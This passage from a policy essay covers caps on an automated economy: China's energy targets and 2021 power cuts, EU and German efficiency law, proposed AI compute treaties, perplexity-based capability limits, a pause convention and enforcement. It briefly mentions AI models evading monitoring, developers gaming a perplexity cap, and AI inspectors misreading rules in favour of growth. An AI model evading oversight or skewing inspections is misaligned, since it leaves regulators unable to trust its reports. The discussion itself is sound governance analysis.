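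Results varied widely between provinces. Li, Miller and colleagues (2026) calculate in *China’s Policy Transition from Energy to Emissions Control* that 22 of 30 provinces met their intensity targets for 2020, but intensity rose in Shanxi and Inner Mongolia, two big coal producers. In Dialogue Earth's *Without a carbon cap, you can’t provide strong support*, sources close to the planning agencies in Inner Mongolia and Shaanxi blamed the hasty approval of too many energy-intensive projects. These provinces had cheap coal and welcomed industries that the richer east no longer wanted. Once the plants were running, officials could meet the targets only by closing them or cutting their power.

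### The power cuts of 2021

Foreign demand for Chinese goods boomed in 2021, and electricity use in the first half of the year was 17% higher than a year earlier. On 12 August the National Development and Reform Commission sent the provinces a table of their progress, the *Barometer of the achievement of dual control targets for energy consumption* (2021). Nine provinces received the highest warning, red, because their energy intensity had risen instead of falling. Ten more were improving too slowly. Eight provinces received a red warning for total energy use, and most of them also had one for intensity.

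The penalty resembled a trigger rule. The NDRC suspended the energy reviews that new high-energy, high-emission projects need before construction in any district of a red province where intensity had risen. Major national projects were exempt. The suspension limited future energy use but did not help provinces meet their 2021 targets, so some restricted existing factories. On 21 September Zhejiang ordered 161 textile and dyeing businesses to stop production until the end of the month. In Caixin's *How China Stumbled Into a Giant Energy Shortage* (2021), a local industry expert said that cloth already in the dye vats would go to waste. Steel mills in neighbouring Jiangsu had received similar orders, one of them for more than two weeks.

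Power stations were running out of coal in the same weeks. The market set the price of coal, and coal futures rose by 90% between January and late September, but the state controlled the price of electricity. Many plants lost money on every unit they sold, so they bought less coal and generated less power. By late September, coal stocks in eight of the most developed provinces were 30% lower than a year before.

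### Separating the two causes

Supply shortages and energy targets had each caused power cuts on their own before 2021. Meidan recalls that in 2003 and 2004, before the targets existed, demand outgrew generating capacity. In 2010 provinces curtailed industry to meet their energy intensity targets, and at the end of 2020 Zhejiang restricted power to stay under its cap on total energy use. The question for 2021 is how much each cause contributed.

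Peng and Dong (2021), in *Tight coal supply and climate-related control result in wide-spread power outages*, counted 22 provinces that had rationed power by 28 September. Twelve named the coal shortage as the main reason. In several of the others, officials rationed power to meet their energy targets.

The targets can hardly explain the power cuts in Jilin and Hunan, which the NDRC listed as on track for both targets. Homes in Jilin, in the north-east, lost power without notice, and Hunan's grid company warned that it had only nine days' coal left. Jiangsu and Yunnan, by contrast, had red warnings for both targets, and Zhejiang had second-level warnings for both. These are the three provinces where Chinese reporters blamed officials for overdoing dual control, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 30 September 2021* (2021).

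The type of restriction also suggests whether a province was responding to a power shortage or trying to meet its energy targets. Factories in Guangdong, Hunan and Anhui had to move their work to off-peak hours, which relieves an overloaded grid but saves little energy over the year. Zhejiang's order stopped work altogether and ended on the last day of the quarter, so it was more likely meant to meet a target. Guangdong is harder to classify because it had red warnings for both targets and a real power shortage.

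The evidence suggests that the coal shortage was the main cause nationally and caused most of the harm to households, while the targets closed many factories in the industrial east and in Yunnan. Tsang reaches a similar conclusion and adds that the provincial targets for 2021 were much like those of earlier years. But demand had surged, and the central government had begun to enforce the targets.

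The economic costs are harder to divide among their causes. Goldman Sachs estimated that the cuts affected 44% of China's industrial activity, but this figure does not measure lost output. Yunnan Aluminium lowered its production forecast for the year by 18%, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese firms warn of hit to bottom line* (2021). Economic growth fell to 4.9% in the third quarter, but MERICS's *China’s economy is facing a cyclical and policy-induced downturn* (2021) attributes the slowdown partly to efforts to control financial risk. Consumption was also weak.

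Part of the cost came from how officials made the cuts. Zhejiang's eight most energy-intensive industries used 43% of its power but contributed 13% of its economic output. Cutting the province's power use by a tenth entirely within those industries would reduce output by roughly 3%, while spreading the same cut evenly across the economy would reduce it by about 10%. Zhejiang did target textiles, but a shutdown at a few hours' notice ruined goods that a planned reduction would have spared. If companies had been able to trade energy quotas, those that gained least from their power could have sold theirs in advance.

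### Exemptions and the move to carbon

On 16 September, before the worst of the power cuts, the NDRC issued a scheme to make dual control more flexible. *China's "dual-control" implementation* (Dong and Feng, 2021) reports that provinces that used more renewable power than required could exclude some of it from their energy totals, and that projects the central government considered strategic could be excluded entirely. A province that met a stricter intensity target could also be exempted from assessment of its total. In an automated economy, this last exemption would remove the only absolute limit on energy use in provinces that were efficient but growing very fast.

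In December the leadership went further and excluded all new renewable energy from the cap on energy use, as well as fuel used as a raw material. S&P Global's *China refines dual-control scheme* (2022) reports that the government's energy-saving plan for 2021 to 2025, published the following month, set no national limit on total use and let provinces adjust their own limits. Specialists had suggested a national limit of 5.5 billion tonnes of coal equivalent or less, a level the country passed in 2023.

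There was a good case for exempting renewables, because a target that counts wind power the same as coal power gives officials no reason to prefer wind. Guangxi, in the south, missed its intensity target for 2020, but by Li and colleagues' figures its carbon dioxide emissions from energy fell by 2% over the five years while most provinces' rose. Some manufacturers that used clean energy still had their power restricted.

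The exemption for raw materials covers coal, oil and gas that factories turn into products such as plastics and fertilizer. Much of the carbon in plastic stays there until someone burns the plastic. But turning coal into chemicals releases a lot of carbon dioxide, and Patel (2026), in *What does China’s 15th ‘five-year plan’ mean for climate change?*, identifies the industry as a notable source of recent emissions growth. The exemption's weakness is that the exempt use can grow without limit, as it could under the ozone treaty's exemption for feedstocks.

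The government decided in December 2021 to move from controlling energy use to controlling carbon emissions. The 15th five-year plan, published in March 2026, drops the binding target for energy intensity and requires a 17% cut in carbon dioxide per unit of GDP by 2030. An absolute limit on emissions is supposed to become the main control once emissions have peaked, but the plan does not contain one. Its binding target for energy supply is now a minimum production capacity, equivalent to 5.8 billion tonnes of coal a year by 2030, up from 5.13 billion in 2025.

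The plan also changes how officials calculate carbon intensity, by adding emissions from industrial processes such as cement-making. Under the new method, China cut its carbon intensity by 17.7% between 2020 and 2025, just short of its 18% target. Lauri Myllyvirta of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air had estimated a cut of only 12% under the old method. Myllyvirta calculates that the new target lets emissions rise by 3% to 6% by 2030, whereas the old method would have required a 2% fall.

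### What a carbon cap leaves out

A strict carbon cap would solve the problem that energy targets handled badly, but it would not limit heat or land use. China's energy use averaged 4.6 terawatts in 2020. Reactors generating that much electricity would give off about 14 terawatts of heat. If the number of reactors then doubled every year, China alone would use up the world's 510-terawatt heat budget in a little over five years, even though its power stations emitted no carbon dioxide.

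Solar panels would use up land instead. Desert panels that average 40 watts of electricity per square metre could supply 4.6 terawatts from about 116,000 square kilometres, just over 1% of China. If their area doubled every year, they would cover three-quarters of the country after six years. They would need less land at first, because electricity does more useful work than the same amount of energy in coal, but this would delay the problem by only a year or two.

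Current policy would not prevent either outcome. A 2026 action plan requires new energy-intensive projects to offset their emissions, according to Energy-Storage.news' *China’s 15th Five-Year Carbon Peaking Action Plan aims to accelerate shift*, but a factory running entirely on nuclear or solar power would have almost nothing to offset. Li and colleagues still recommend holding down energy demand, since a smaller energy system is easier to convert to clean sources. In an economy that doubled every year, demand would matter even after the conversion.

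The exemption for renewables would fit a heat cap fairly well. But the move to carbon control gives nuclear power the same favourable treatment, and favouring nuclear power would not fit a heat cap.

### The European Union and Germany

The European Union still limits energy use itself. Its Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires member countries to hold their combined final energy use to 763 million tonnes of oil equivalent in 2030, about 15% less than they used in 2023. Final energy is what reaches homes, vehicles, offices and factories. The limit binds the EU as a whole, but each country's share is only indicative, so exceeding it does not by itself break the law. Countries are, however, legally required to achieve new energy savings every year.

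Germany set its own targets in its Energy Efficiency Act, also in 2023. By 2030 the country is to use 26.5% less final energy than in 2008, and 39.3% less primary energy, which includes losses in power stations. Final energy use had fallen by roughly a tenth by 2023. The Act sets no quotas for individual companies or households, so none of them will have exceeded a limit if the country misses its targets.

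Final energy is a poor measure of heat. It leaves out the heat that power stations lose and fuel used as a raw material, but includes rooftop solar power, which adds comparatively little heat. The Bundesrat (2026), the chamber that represents Germany's states, also objects to counting rooftop solar, but argues that doing so gives owners less incentive to install solar heating, because the heat counts towards the energy use they are supposed to cut. Another Bundesrat paper proposes that the EU stop counting renewable energy produced at buildings as final energy, an exemption much like the one China's provinces won in 2021.

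Germany's governing coalition promised in 2025 to cut the Act back to what EU law requires. The economics ministry's draft of April 2026 left the national targets unchanged, as a Bundestag paper notes. But Deneff, an association of businesses that sell energy-saving services and so have an interest in strict rules, complained that the draft would weaken the mechanisms for reaching those targets, according to E & M powernews' *Efficiency Act loses effect* (2026). In June the government introduced its bill, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Beschleunigung der Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie* (2026), and conceded in it that Germany had still not fully implemented the directive, eight months after the deadline.

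### When a cap starts to bind

Yearly targets encourage provinces to leave compliance until the end of the year. A province that runs 10% over its allowance for nine months has to run 30% under it for the last three. Faster growth makes this much worse. If a province's industry doubles every year and its yearly allowance would just cover its January rate of energy use, it will use up the allowance in early October. It will then have to shut everything down until New Year, with 69% more plant standing idle than it had in January. Monthly allowances would reveal the problem sooner, but the better remedy is to limit construction, as the NDRC did when it suspended reviews of new projects. Even that would be late for an automated economy, because the warnings covered half a year.

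Targets also give people a reason to falsify figures. In 2021 a company in Inner Mongolia became the first in China caught faking emissions data, Carbon Brief reports. It had changed the dates on an authentic report to hide about 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which could have saved it some 100 million yuan, or $15 million. Exaggerating output can also make a region appear to meet an intensity target. In 2018 Inner Mongolia's government admitted that about 40% of the industrial output it had reported for 2016 did not exist. Officials had other reasons to inflate that number, but doing so would also have made the region look more energy-efficient.

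Energy statistics can also be badly wrong without anyone falsifying them. In 2015 China raised its estimate of the coal it had burned in 2012 by about 17%, after an economic census found unreported use. The correction took three years, long enough for an industry that doubled every year to grow eightfold. Energy use was still easier to check than greenhouse gas emissions when China chose to switch to carbon targets. In 2021 its provinces had offices that audited companies' energy figures, while the national inventory of greenhouse gases was six years behind.

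The targets helped cut energy intensity by 26.4% between 2012 and 2021, though part of that fall came from the growth of services and would have happened anyway. The later switch from energy to carbon targets was not just a concession to industry, since carbon is a better target for a government worried mainly about the climate. But that doesn't justify the exemption for strategic projects or the new way of calculating carbon intensity. It also doesn't explain why the limit on total energy disappeared four years before the plan that was supposed to control carbon instead, or why that plan still has no limit on total emissions.

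No country in the krill fishery could raise the catch limit alone, but China's central government could change its energy limits whenever it liked, and it also wanted the growth they restricted. It seldom had to raise a limit openly, because it could exclude some energy use from the total or calculate the target differently. A law that made a cap hard to raise would therefore need to make it just as hard to add exemptions or change how energy use is measured.

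## Proposed limits on AI computing: capping an input to growth

Governments could limit an input that machines need instead of limiting the damage they do. AI chips are the obvious candidate, because an automated economy would need them to run its robots and very few companies make them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies a machine essential for making those processors. The ozone treaty relied on a similar bottleneck, the few dozen plants that made CFCs.

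People who propose limits on computing mostly want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at all mental tasks, and rarely aim to protect land or the climate. Most of them would cap training, the long calculation that gives an AI model its abilities. Companies then run the trained model, often in many copies. A cap on training restricts what AI can do, but the size of an automated economy would depend more on how many copies are running, how many robots they control and how much energy the robots use.

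### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. It would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies could use up to 10²² operations without approval. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, they would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine the code and the data. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Additional training of an existing model would have a lower ceiling of 10²³, so that companies could not keep improving the large models they already have.

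To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered building. Countries would have 120 days to compile the register and would update it at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week but need two years for 10²⁴, so a group small enough to go unregistered would be of little use for training a forbidden model. Inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun calculations to check the operator's declarations. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

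Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres with about 10,000 chips, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find.

The ceiling is a preset cap of 10²⁴ training operations, which between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025. AI companies would have to abandon their main line of research to comply, whereas nobody had to catch less krill when that limit became firm in 2007. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign a treaty imposing the cap. They still reject waiting for clearer evidence, because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to control every computer that could run it.

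### What a training cap leaves uncapped

MIRI's ceiling could prevent an automated economy from starting if machines that can do every job need better models than the treaty allows. If good enough models already existed, the ceiling would not slow the economy's growth. The draft treaty lets companies keep running existing AI, and MIRI's *Summary* lists industrial automation as a permitted use. Owners could therefore double the number of robots every year without training a new model.

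One clause could limit scale by allowing the treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, to cap the number of AI chips made each year. If output stayed level and each chip lasted five years, the number in use would stop growing once it reached five years' output. If each robot also needed a fixed amount of computing, the number of robots would stop growing too. But the clause is optional, and both countries would have to agree to use it. Its purpose is to stop anyone from stockpiling chips before leaving the treaty.

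The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes much looser limits in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*. No model could use more than 10²⁷ operations in total, a thousand times MIRI's ceiling. Aguirre would also cap each running system at 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. If every robot needed one such chip, a single system could control 100,000 robots, and its owner could set up as many systems as the factories required.

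Aguirre describes a tool that could limit the total amount of AI computing. Chips can contain a meter that allows a set amount of computing and then stops the chip until a regulator renews its licence. Regulators could fix the total they license each year and auction it. This would cap the computing used to run AI, although Aguirre suggests using the meter to control individual models.

An earlier draft treaty, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil (2023), has the same 10²⁴ ceiling as MIRI's but also bans possessing or using any model above it. That would restrain an automated economy if its robots depended on very large models. But if smaller models were good enough, companies could copy them without limit.

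| Proposal | Training ceiling, operations | Limit on running AI | What could still grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | None on existing models, but an optional cap on chip output | Robots using existing models |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ operations a second per system | The number of systems |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²⁴ | Ban on using models above the ceiling | Copies of smaller models |

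A limit on AI research could even speed up physical growth. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies use no more than 15% of their computing to make AI more capable. They estimate that this would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. The freed chips would mostly serve customers. In one illustration, research falls from 64% of a company's computing to 19%, and the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. If those customers were factories, the company could supply nearly three times as much machine labour as before. The proposal is therefore sensible for someone worried about superintelligence, but not for someone trying to limit heat or land use.

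Chips are also only one input to industry. A company that could not buy enough of them might use simpler machines that follow fixed programs, and MIRI's draft does not restrict trade in ordinary processors between member countries. The bottleneck in chip supply may not last, because an economy that could build any machine could also build its own chip factories. Energy is harder to do without because every machine needs it. Nearly all of that energy ends up as heat, so limiting fuel would be almost the same as limiting the harm from that heat.

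### Why fixed thresholds erode

A fixed limit on computing permits better AI every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year as researchers find better methods. After t years, a company that stayed at MIRI's ceiling could therefore build a model that would originally have taken

10²⁴ × 3ᵗ

operations. That is 81 times the ceiling after four years. The permitted amount, measured by what it can achieve, doubles every seven and a half months, faster than the automated economy that other caps are supposed to restrain.

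The limit on unregistered chips erodes in the same way. After three years, less than one H100 would be able to do what 16 could do at the start. After four or five, an ordinary home computer might be enough. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of seven on its own. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as computing, which would mean monitoring thousands or tens of thousands of scientists.

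Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Those models include some of the most capable in the world, yet each took less than a tenth of the computing that Aguirre's 10²⁷ ceiling would allow. Aguirre anticipated that the ceiling could become outdated and made it adjustable, but a regulator who waits until a new model is released to find that the threshold is too high is regulating reactively.

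Under MIRI's draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either the United States or China could refuse approval, so the looser limit would return if they disagreed. The treaty could instead set a ceiling that falls by two-thirds every year unless both countries vote to stop the reductions. The ceiling would then keep falling if they disagreed, though the schedule would be wrong if research sped up or slowed down.

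Efficiency gains could also make a cap on the computing used to run AI ineffective. If the computing needed to control each robot also fell by two-thirds a year, a fixed stock of chips could control three times as many robots every year, more than enough for an economy that doubled every year. These gains would eventually end, and nobody knows whether the computing needed to run AI would fall as fast as the computing needed to train it has.

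Gains in efficiency weaken a cap on computing, but not caps on heat or land. If a factory doubles the goods it makes from each watt, a watt still warms the Earth by the same amount, so people get more goods and the cap protects the climate as well as before. With computing, the danger depends on what the operations accomplish, so every gain in efficiency makes a fixed number of operations more dangerous.

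### Measuring ability instead

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that would avoid this erosion by tracking the model itself. *People must remain in control of the future*, by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

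Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. It shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, called pretraining. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word (or part of a word) that actually came next at position i, then over N words

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a cap on ability would set a minimum perplexity. A company that reached the minimum with a third of the computing would still have to stop there. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, who considers perplexity "directionally much better" than computing alone for this reason.

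Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but identifies three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that it misses everything a model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and developers reward good results. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, shows that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. In the same figures, GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

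Kaplan also objects that developers could very easily evade the limit by changing their training to raise the loss without making the model less capable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest how easy this might be, noting that a very capable model could surely do without the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, because it would give every Z a very low probability, but it could still write software or design a factory.

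The remaining drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's related worry that companies could spend the pause looking for better training methods. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

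The two companies' views are closer than this suggests. Pachocki had proposed using perplexity alongside other measurements and acknowledged that it misses later training. Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing AI. The larger gap is in enforcement. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

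Limiting AI ability would not limit the size of industry, even if ability could be measured perfectly. An automated economy needs machines that can do people's jobs, but they need not be cleverer than people. Altman and Brockman's limits concern how far AI may exceed human ability, so such an economy could grow to any size without reaching them.

### A pause to negotiate other limits

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes a trigger rule that could lead to limits on physical resources. Governments would agree in advance on a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide when the world had crossed that threshold, using technical tests, investment in AI and economic statistics as guidelines. The United States would commit beforehand to respond by pausing development of the most advanced AI for one month and holding a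 convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

The delegates would draft treaties on whatever the explosion was about to change, from new weapons to the rights of digital minds. MacAskill's list includes restrictions on energy use, which could slow AI indirectly. It also includes rules for the deuterium in seawater, a fuel for fusion reactors, and for the ocean's surface, where companies could put solar panels. Both resources would suddenly become valuable.

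A yearly limit on deuterium extraction would make more sense as a way to cap heat than to conserve fuel, since the oceans hold enough deuterium for about a billion years even at 25 times present energy use. The limit would be hard to enforce, because a reactor giving off three gigawatts of heat might need as little as 300 kilograms of deuterium a year.

A heat cap would encourage companies to install solar panels at sea. Open water reflects only about 6% of sunlight, so panels that reflect 5% would add about 0.05 units of heat for each unit of electricity, compared with 1.5 in pale desert. But to generate 340 terawatts, companies would have to cover more than 2% of the ocean, even if it were as sunny as a desert. The panels would shade the life beneath them, so the use of ocean surface would need its own limit.

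MacAskill answers several objections to the convention. The United States might prefer to race ahead and take all the gains, but MacAskill argues that a pause would reduce the risk that rivals steal American models or attack first, and that the country would lose little by pausing if its lead were longer than a month. Sceptics may also say that the United States would soon be powerful enough to ignore the agreements. MacAskill replies that it might keep its word anyway, and that the treaties could include guarantees, such as a requirement to develop further AI through an international project. This is the weakest of the replies, because a country that did not want to be bound could refuse the guarantees too.

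Another difficulty is that if AI improved over days or weeks, the explosion could be well under way before delegates arrived. MacAskill thinks it would more likely take months or a few years, and suggests starting the pause as soon as the threshold is crossed. A reader of the proposal had the opposite worry, that everyone might wait for an explosion that never comes while slower dangers build up.

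The threshold could leave enough time to negotiate physical limits, because it would measure AI, which would probably advance before heavy industry did. A month is far too short to settle a cap on energy use, and the ozone treaty took about four years from the discovery of the ozone hole to the first limits. In Binder's model, electricity output takes 4.3 years to double for the first time. Negotiators who started at the beginning of that period could spend four years on a treaty and still bring it into force before electricity use had doubled. If they started once industry was doubling every year, industry would grow 16-fold during those four years.

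MacAskill regards early regulation of each issue as the best alternative to the convention, but prefers to wait because delegates would later understand the situation better and could use AI to help them deliberate. That is a good reason to postpone rules for technologies nobody has invented, but a weaker reason to postpone rules for waste heat, because the physics is already clear. Governments could agree now on a provisional energy cap that would take effect at the threshold unless the convention replaced it. This would give the countries that wanted to grow fastest a reason to negotiate.

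### When a limit should end

Supporters of computing limits usually regard them as temporary, but seldom say what would end them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for guidance in arms-control and environmental treaties, including the ozone treaty, and found that none includes conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly cover how a country can leave.

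Finke compares several conditions for loosening a cap on training. A fixed end date is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is most closely related to the danger, but people would argue about whether it was enough. A period without AI accidents is easier to check, but it may be weak evidence that more powerful systems are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an accident.

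Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organization would propose conditions for loosening the cap. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a large data centre has taken. MIRI's draft agreement could last for decades and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw.

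A fixed term suits a problem that research might solve, but Finke warns that companies could spend the final years preparing for the limit to end. This would be a serious flaw in a cap on heat or land. Idle factories give off almost no heat, so companies expecting a heat cap to expire could build them in advance and switch them all on when it ends. Even if the cap had kept industry from growing for five years, the delayed growth would then happen just as fast as it would have without the cap.

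Finke also suggests that a restriction based on an accurate measure of the danger, rather than a proxy such as computing, might not need conditions for loosening it. A heat cap comes close to this, since new discoveries will not change how much warming each watt causes. The cap would therefore need no end date, only a procedure for raising it when, for example, industry had removed enough carbon dioxide from the air to allow for more heat.

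## Who could enforce a cap on an automated economy

A cap on an automated economy would have to bind countries as well as companies, because a country that ignored it could soon outgrow those that complied. Binder expects this incentive to defeat attempts to ban the robots altogether. If one American state banned them, builders would move to a neighboring state. If the United States gave them up and China did not, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. Even if both gave them up, they would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing them, and Binder concludes that at least one would accept them.

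A cap would delay the temptation until industry reached the limit, but by then industry would be much larger and the machines would already be in place.

### What a head start is worth

If two equal countries both double their output every year, the one that starts growing two years earlier will have four times the other's output. With a 30-year doubling time, the same lead gives it only about 5% more. Binder points out that military power rests on industrial capacity, and that an automated country would need few workers or soldiers, so a small one could outgun a much more populous neighbour. Governments might therefore break a cap because they fear another government is about to break it.

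Suppose most countries stay at the cap, but one country with 1% of their combined industry starts doubling its industry every year. It will have 4% as much industry as the others after two years, 16% after four, and 64% after six, and it will overtake all of them combined during the seventh. If the others were holding their waste heat at a cap of 255 terawatts, total waste heat would reach the 510-terawatt danger level at that point. The other countries could offset the extra heat by closing their own factories, but that would weaken them further.

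In the second year, the others could outproduce the offender by at least 25 to one, but by the sixth the ratio would fall to about three to two. Enforcers would therefore have to act in the first few years, when the breach would still look too small to justify a confrontation.

### What each enforcer could see and stop

National governments have the strongest powers, but only at home. They hold the records on fuel, land and buildings, and they can seal a plant or cut off its power within days. But they also want the growth that a cap restricts. Binder adds that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which gives citizens some influence over them. A government that got its income from machines could ignore its people, as some rulers who get theirs from oil already do. Voters who wanted to protect farmland might lose their influence at about the time the cap began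 to matter.

An agreement between the United States and China would need only two signatures. Each country has satellites and intelligence services to watch the other, and together they could put heavy pressure on everyone else. The two governments have discussed AI, but as of December 2026 they had not agreed on any binding limit on computing, energy use or industrial growth. If they did, no higher authority could punish either one for a violation. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI draft treaty, Scher (2025) worries that both might hide some of their chips before inspectors arrived and put leading scientists to work on secret projects.

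Secrecy matters less for a cap on heat. A hidden one-gigawatt plant would have to double more than 11 times to reach 1% of a 255-terawatt cap. Other countries would almost certainly notice well before that, but they would find it harder to agree on a response.

A wider treaty body could include the countries that a deal between two powers leaves out. Scher would model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites in dozens of countries. Members could demand an inspection of any suspicious site, and some inspectors could work permanently inside the plants, as inspectors do at American nuclear power stations. Penalties would escalate from closer monitoring to economic sanctions, visa bans and frozen assets, with the destruction of facilities as a last resort.

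Each of these penalties has a precedent, but not all are encouraging. UN sanctions on North Korea legally bind every member state, but some have broken them, and North Korea still built nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel have attacked Iran's nuclear programme with malware and air strikes. Force would achieve less against an automated economy, because a country that lost half its industry in an attack could rebuild it in about a year. A treaty body could also be unable to act if it needed consensus, as the krill commission does.

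Suppliers of scarce inputs could act fastest, since they only have to stop shipping. Scher estimates that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips. Binder expects machine tools to be scarce too in the early years, when investors would be outbidding one another for them. Withholding both would therefore slow a country most when enforcement is most useful. But chips already delivered would keep working, and the country might eventually make its own.

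Suppliers would also be turning away their best customers. Scher contrasts the market for CFCs, worth around $10 billion at the time of the ozone treaty, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. This exaggerates the difference, because it compares the size of a market with the value of a company, but the chip industry plainly has far more to lose than CFC makers did. Suppliers would probably refuse such orders only if their governments forced them to.

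| Enforcer | What it can see | What it can stop | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National government | Fuel, land and building records at home | Any plant on its territory | Days to months | Wants the growth itself |
| United States and China | Large sites anywhere, by satellite | Many exports of chips and machinery | Months, if both agree | Nobody can punish either of them |
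| Treaty body | Declared and suspected sites in member countries | Little, unless members impose penalties | Months to years | Vetoes and non-members |
| Suppliers | Their customers' orders | New deliveries | Days | Stockpiles and new rivals |

AI systems could help any of these enforcers by checking every fuel record and satellite image as it came in. But if the inspectors ran on the same model as the factories they inspected, both could share a fault, such as misreading a rule in favour of growth. Adding copies of the same inspector would not help much. If each inspector misses one violation in 100, two independent inspectors will both miss the same violation only once in 10,000 cases, but two copies of one model may both miss it once in 100. Governments could reduce this risk by using models from different developers, relying on simple physical meters, and having people recheck a random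 sample of sites. They would also have to decide beforehand whether an AI inspector could close a plant or only report it.

### Why a known threshold helps

Enforcement would be easier if countries had their own reasons to stay within the cap. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested whether fear of a catastrophe provides such a reason. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1 for a common pool, and kept any money left over. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost about €15.

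Half the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. The others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, and a computerized wheel picked the number after they had contributed. Before contributing, all the players could propose a target for the group and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss, but none of the 20 other groups did. Those groups proposed higher targets, about 167 chips on average, but contributed fewer than 80. Only about a fifth of their members gave as much as they had pledged, compared with 98% in the groups that knew the threshold. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which in some games ranged from €10 to €20, made no significant difference.

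The incentives explain most of this. If the threshold is 150 and the other nine players give 15 chips each, the tenth can complete the pool for €6 and avoid losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. The player who buys it gains €0.20, made up of €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 payment, but spends €1 because the cheap chips only cover the first 100. The chip is worth €2 to the group, so every player would like somebody else to buy it.

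The same reasoning shows how narrow the uncertainty has to be. A player has reason to keep contributing, provided the others do, only if

R ≤ X / (c − b)

where R is the width of the range in chips, X is the loss, c is the price of an expensive chip and b is the payment each player receives per chip. With X = 15, c = 1 and b = 0.05, the range can be at most 15.8 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with ranges on either side of that line:

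| Possible thresholds | Groups that contributed enough to be sure of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. The results for the fixed threshold and the widest range match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably come from the same groups and not from a repeat of the experiment.

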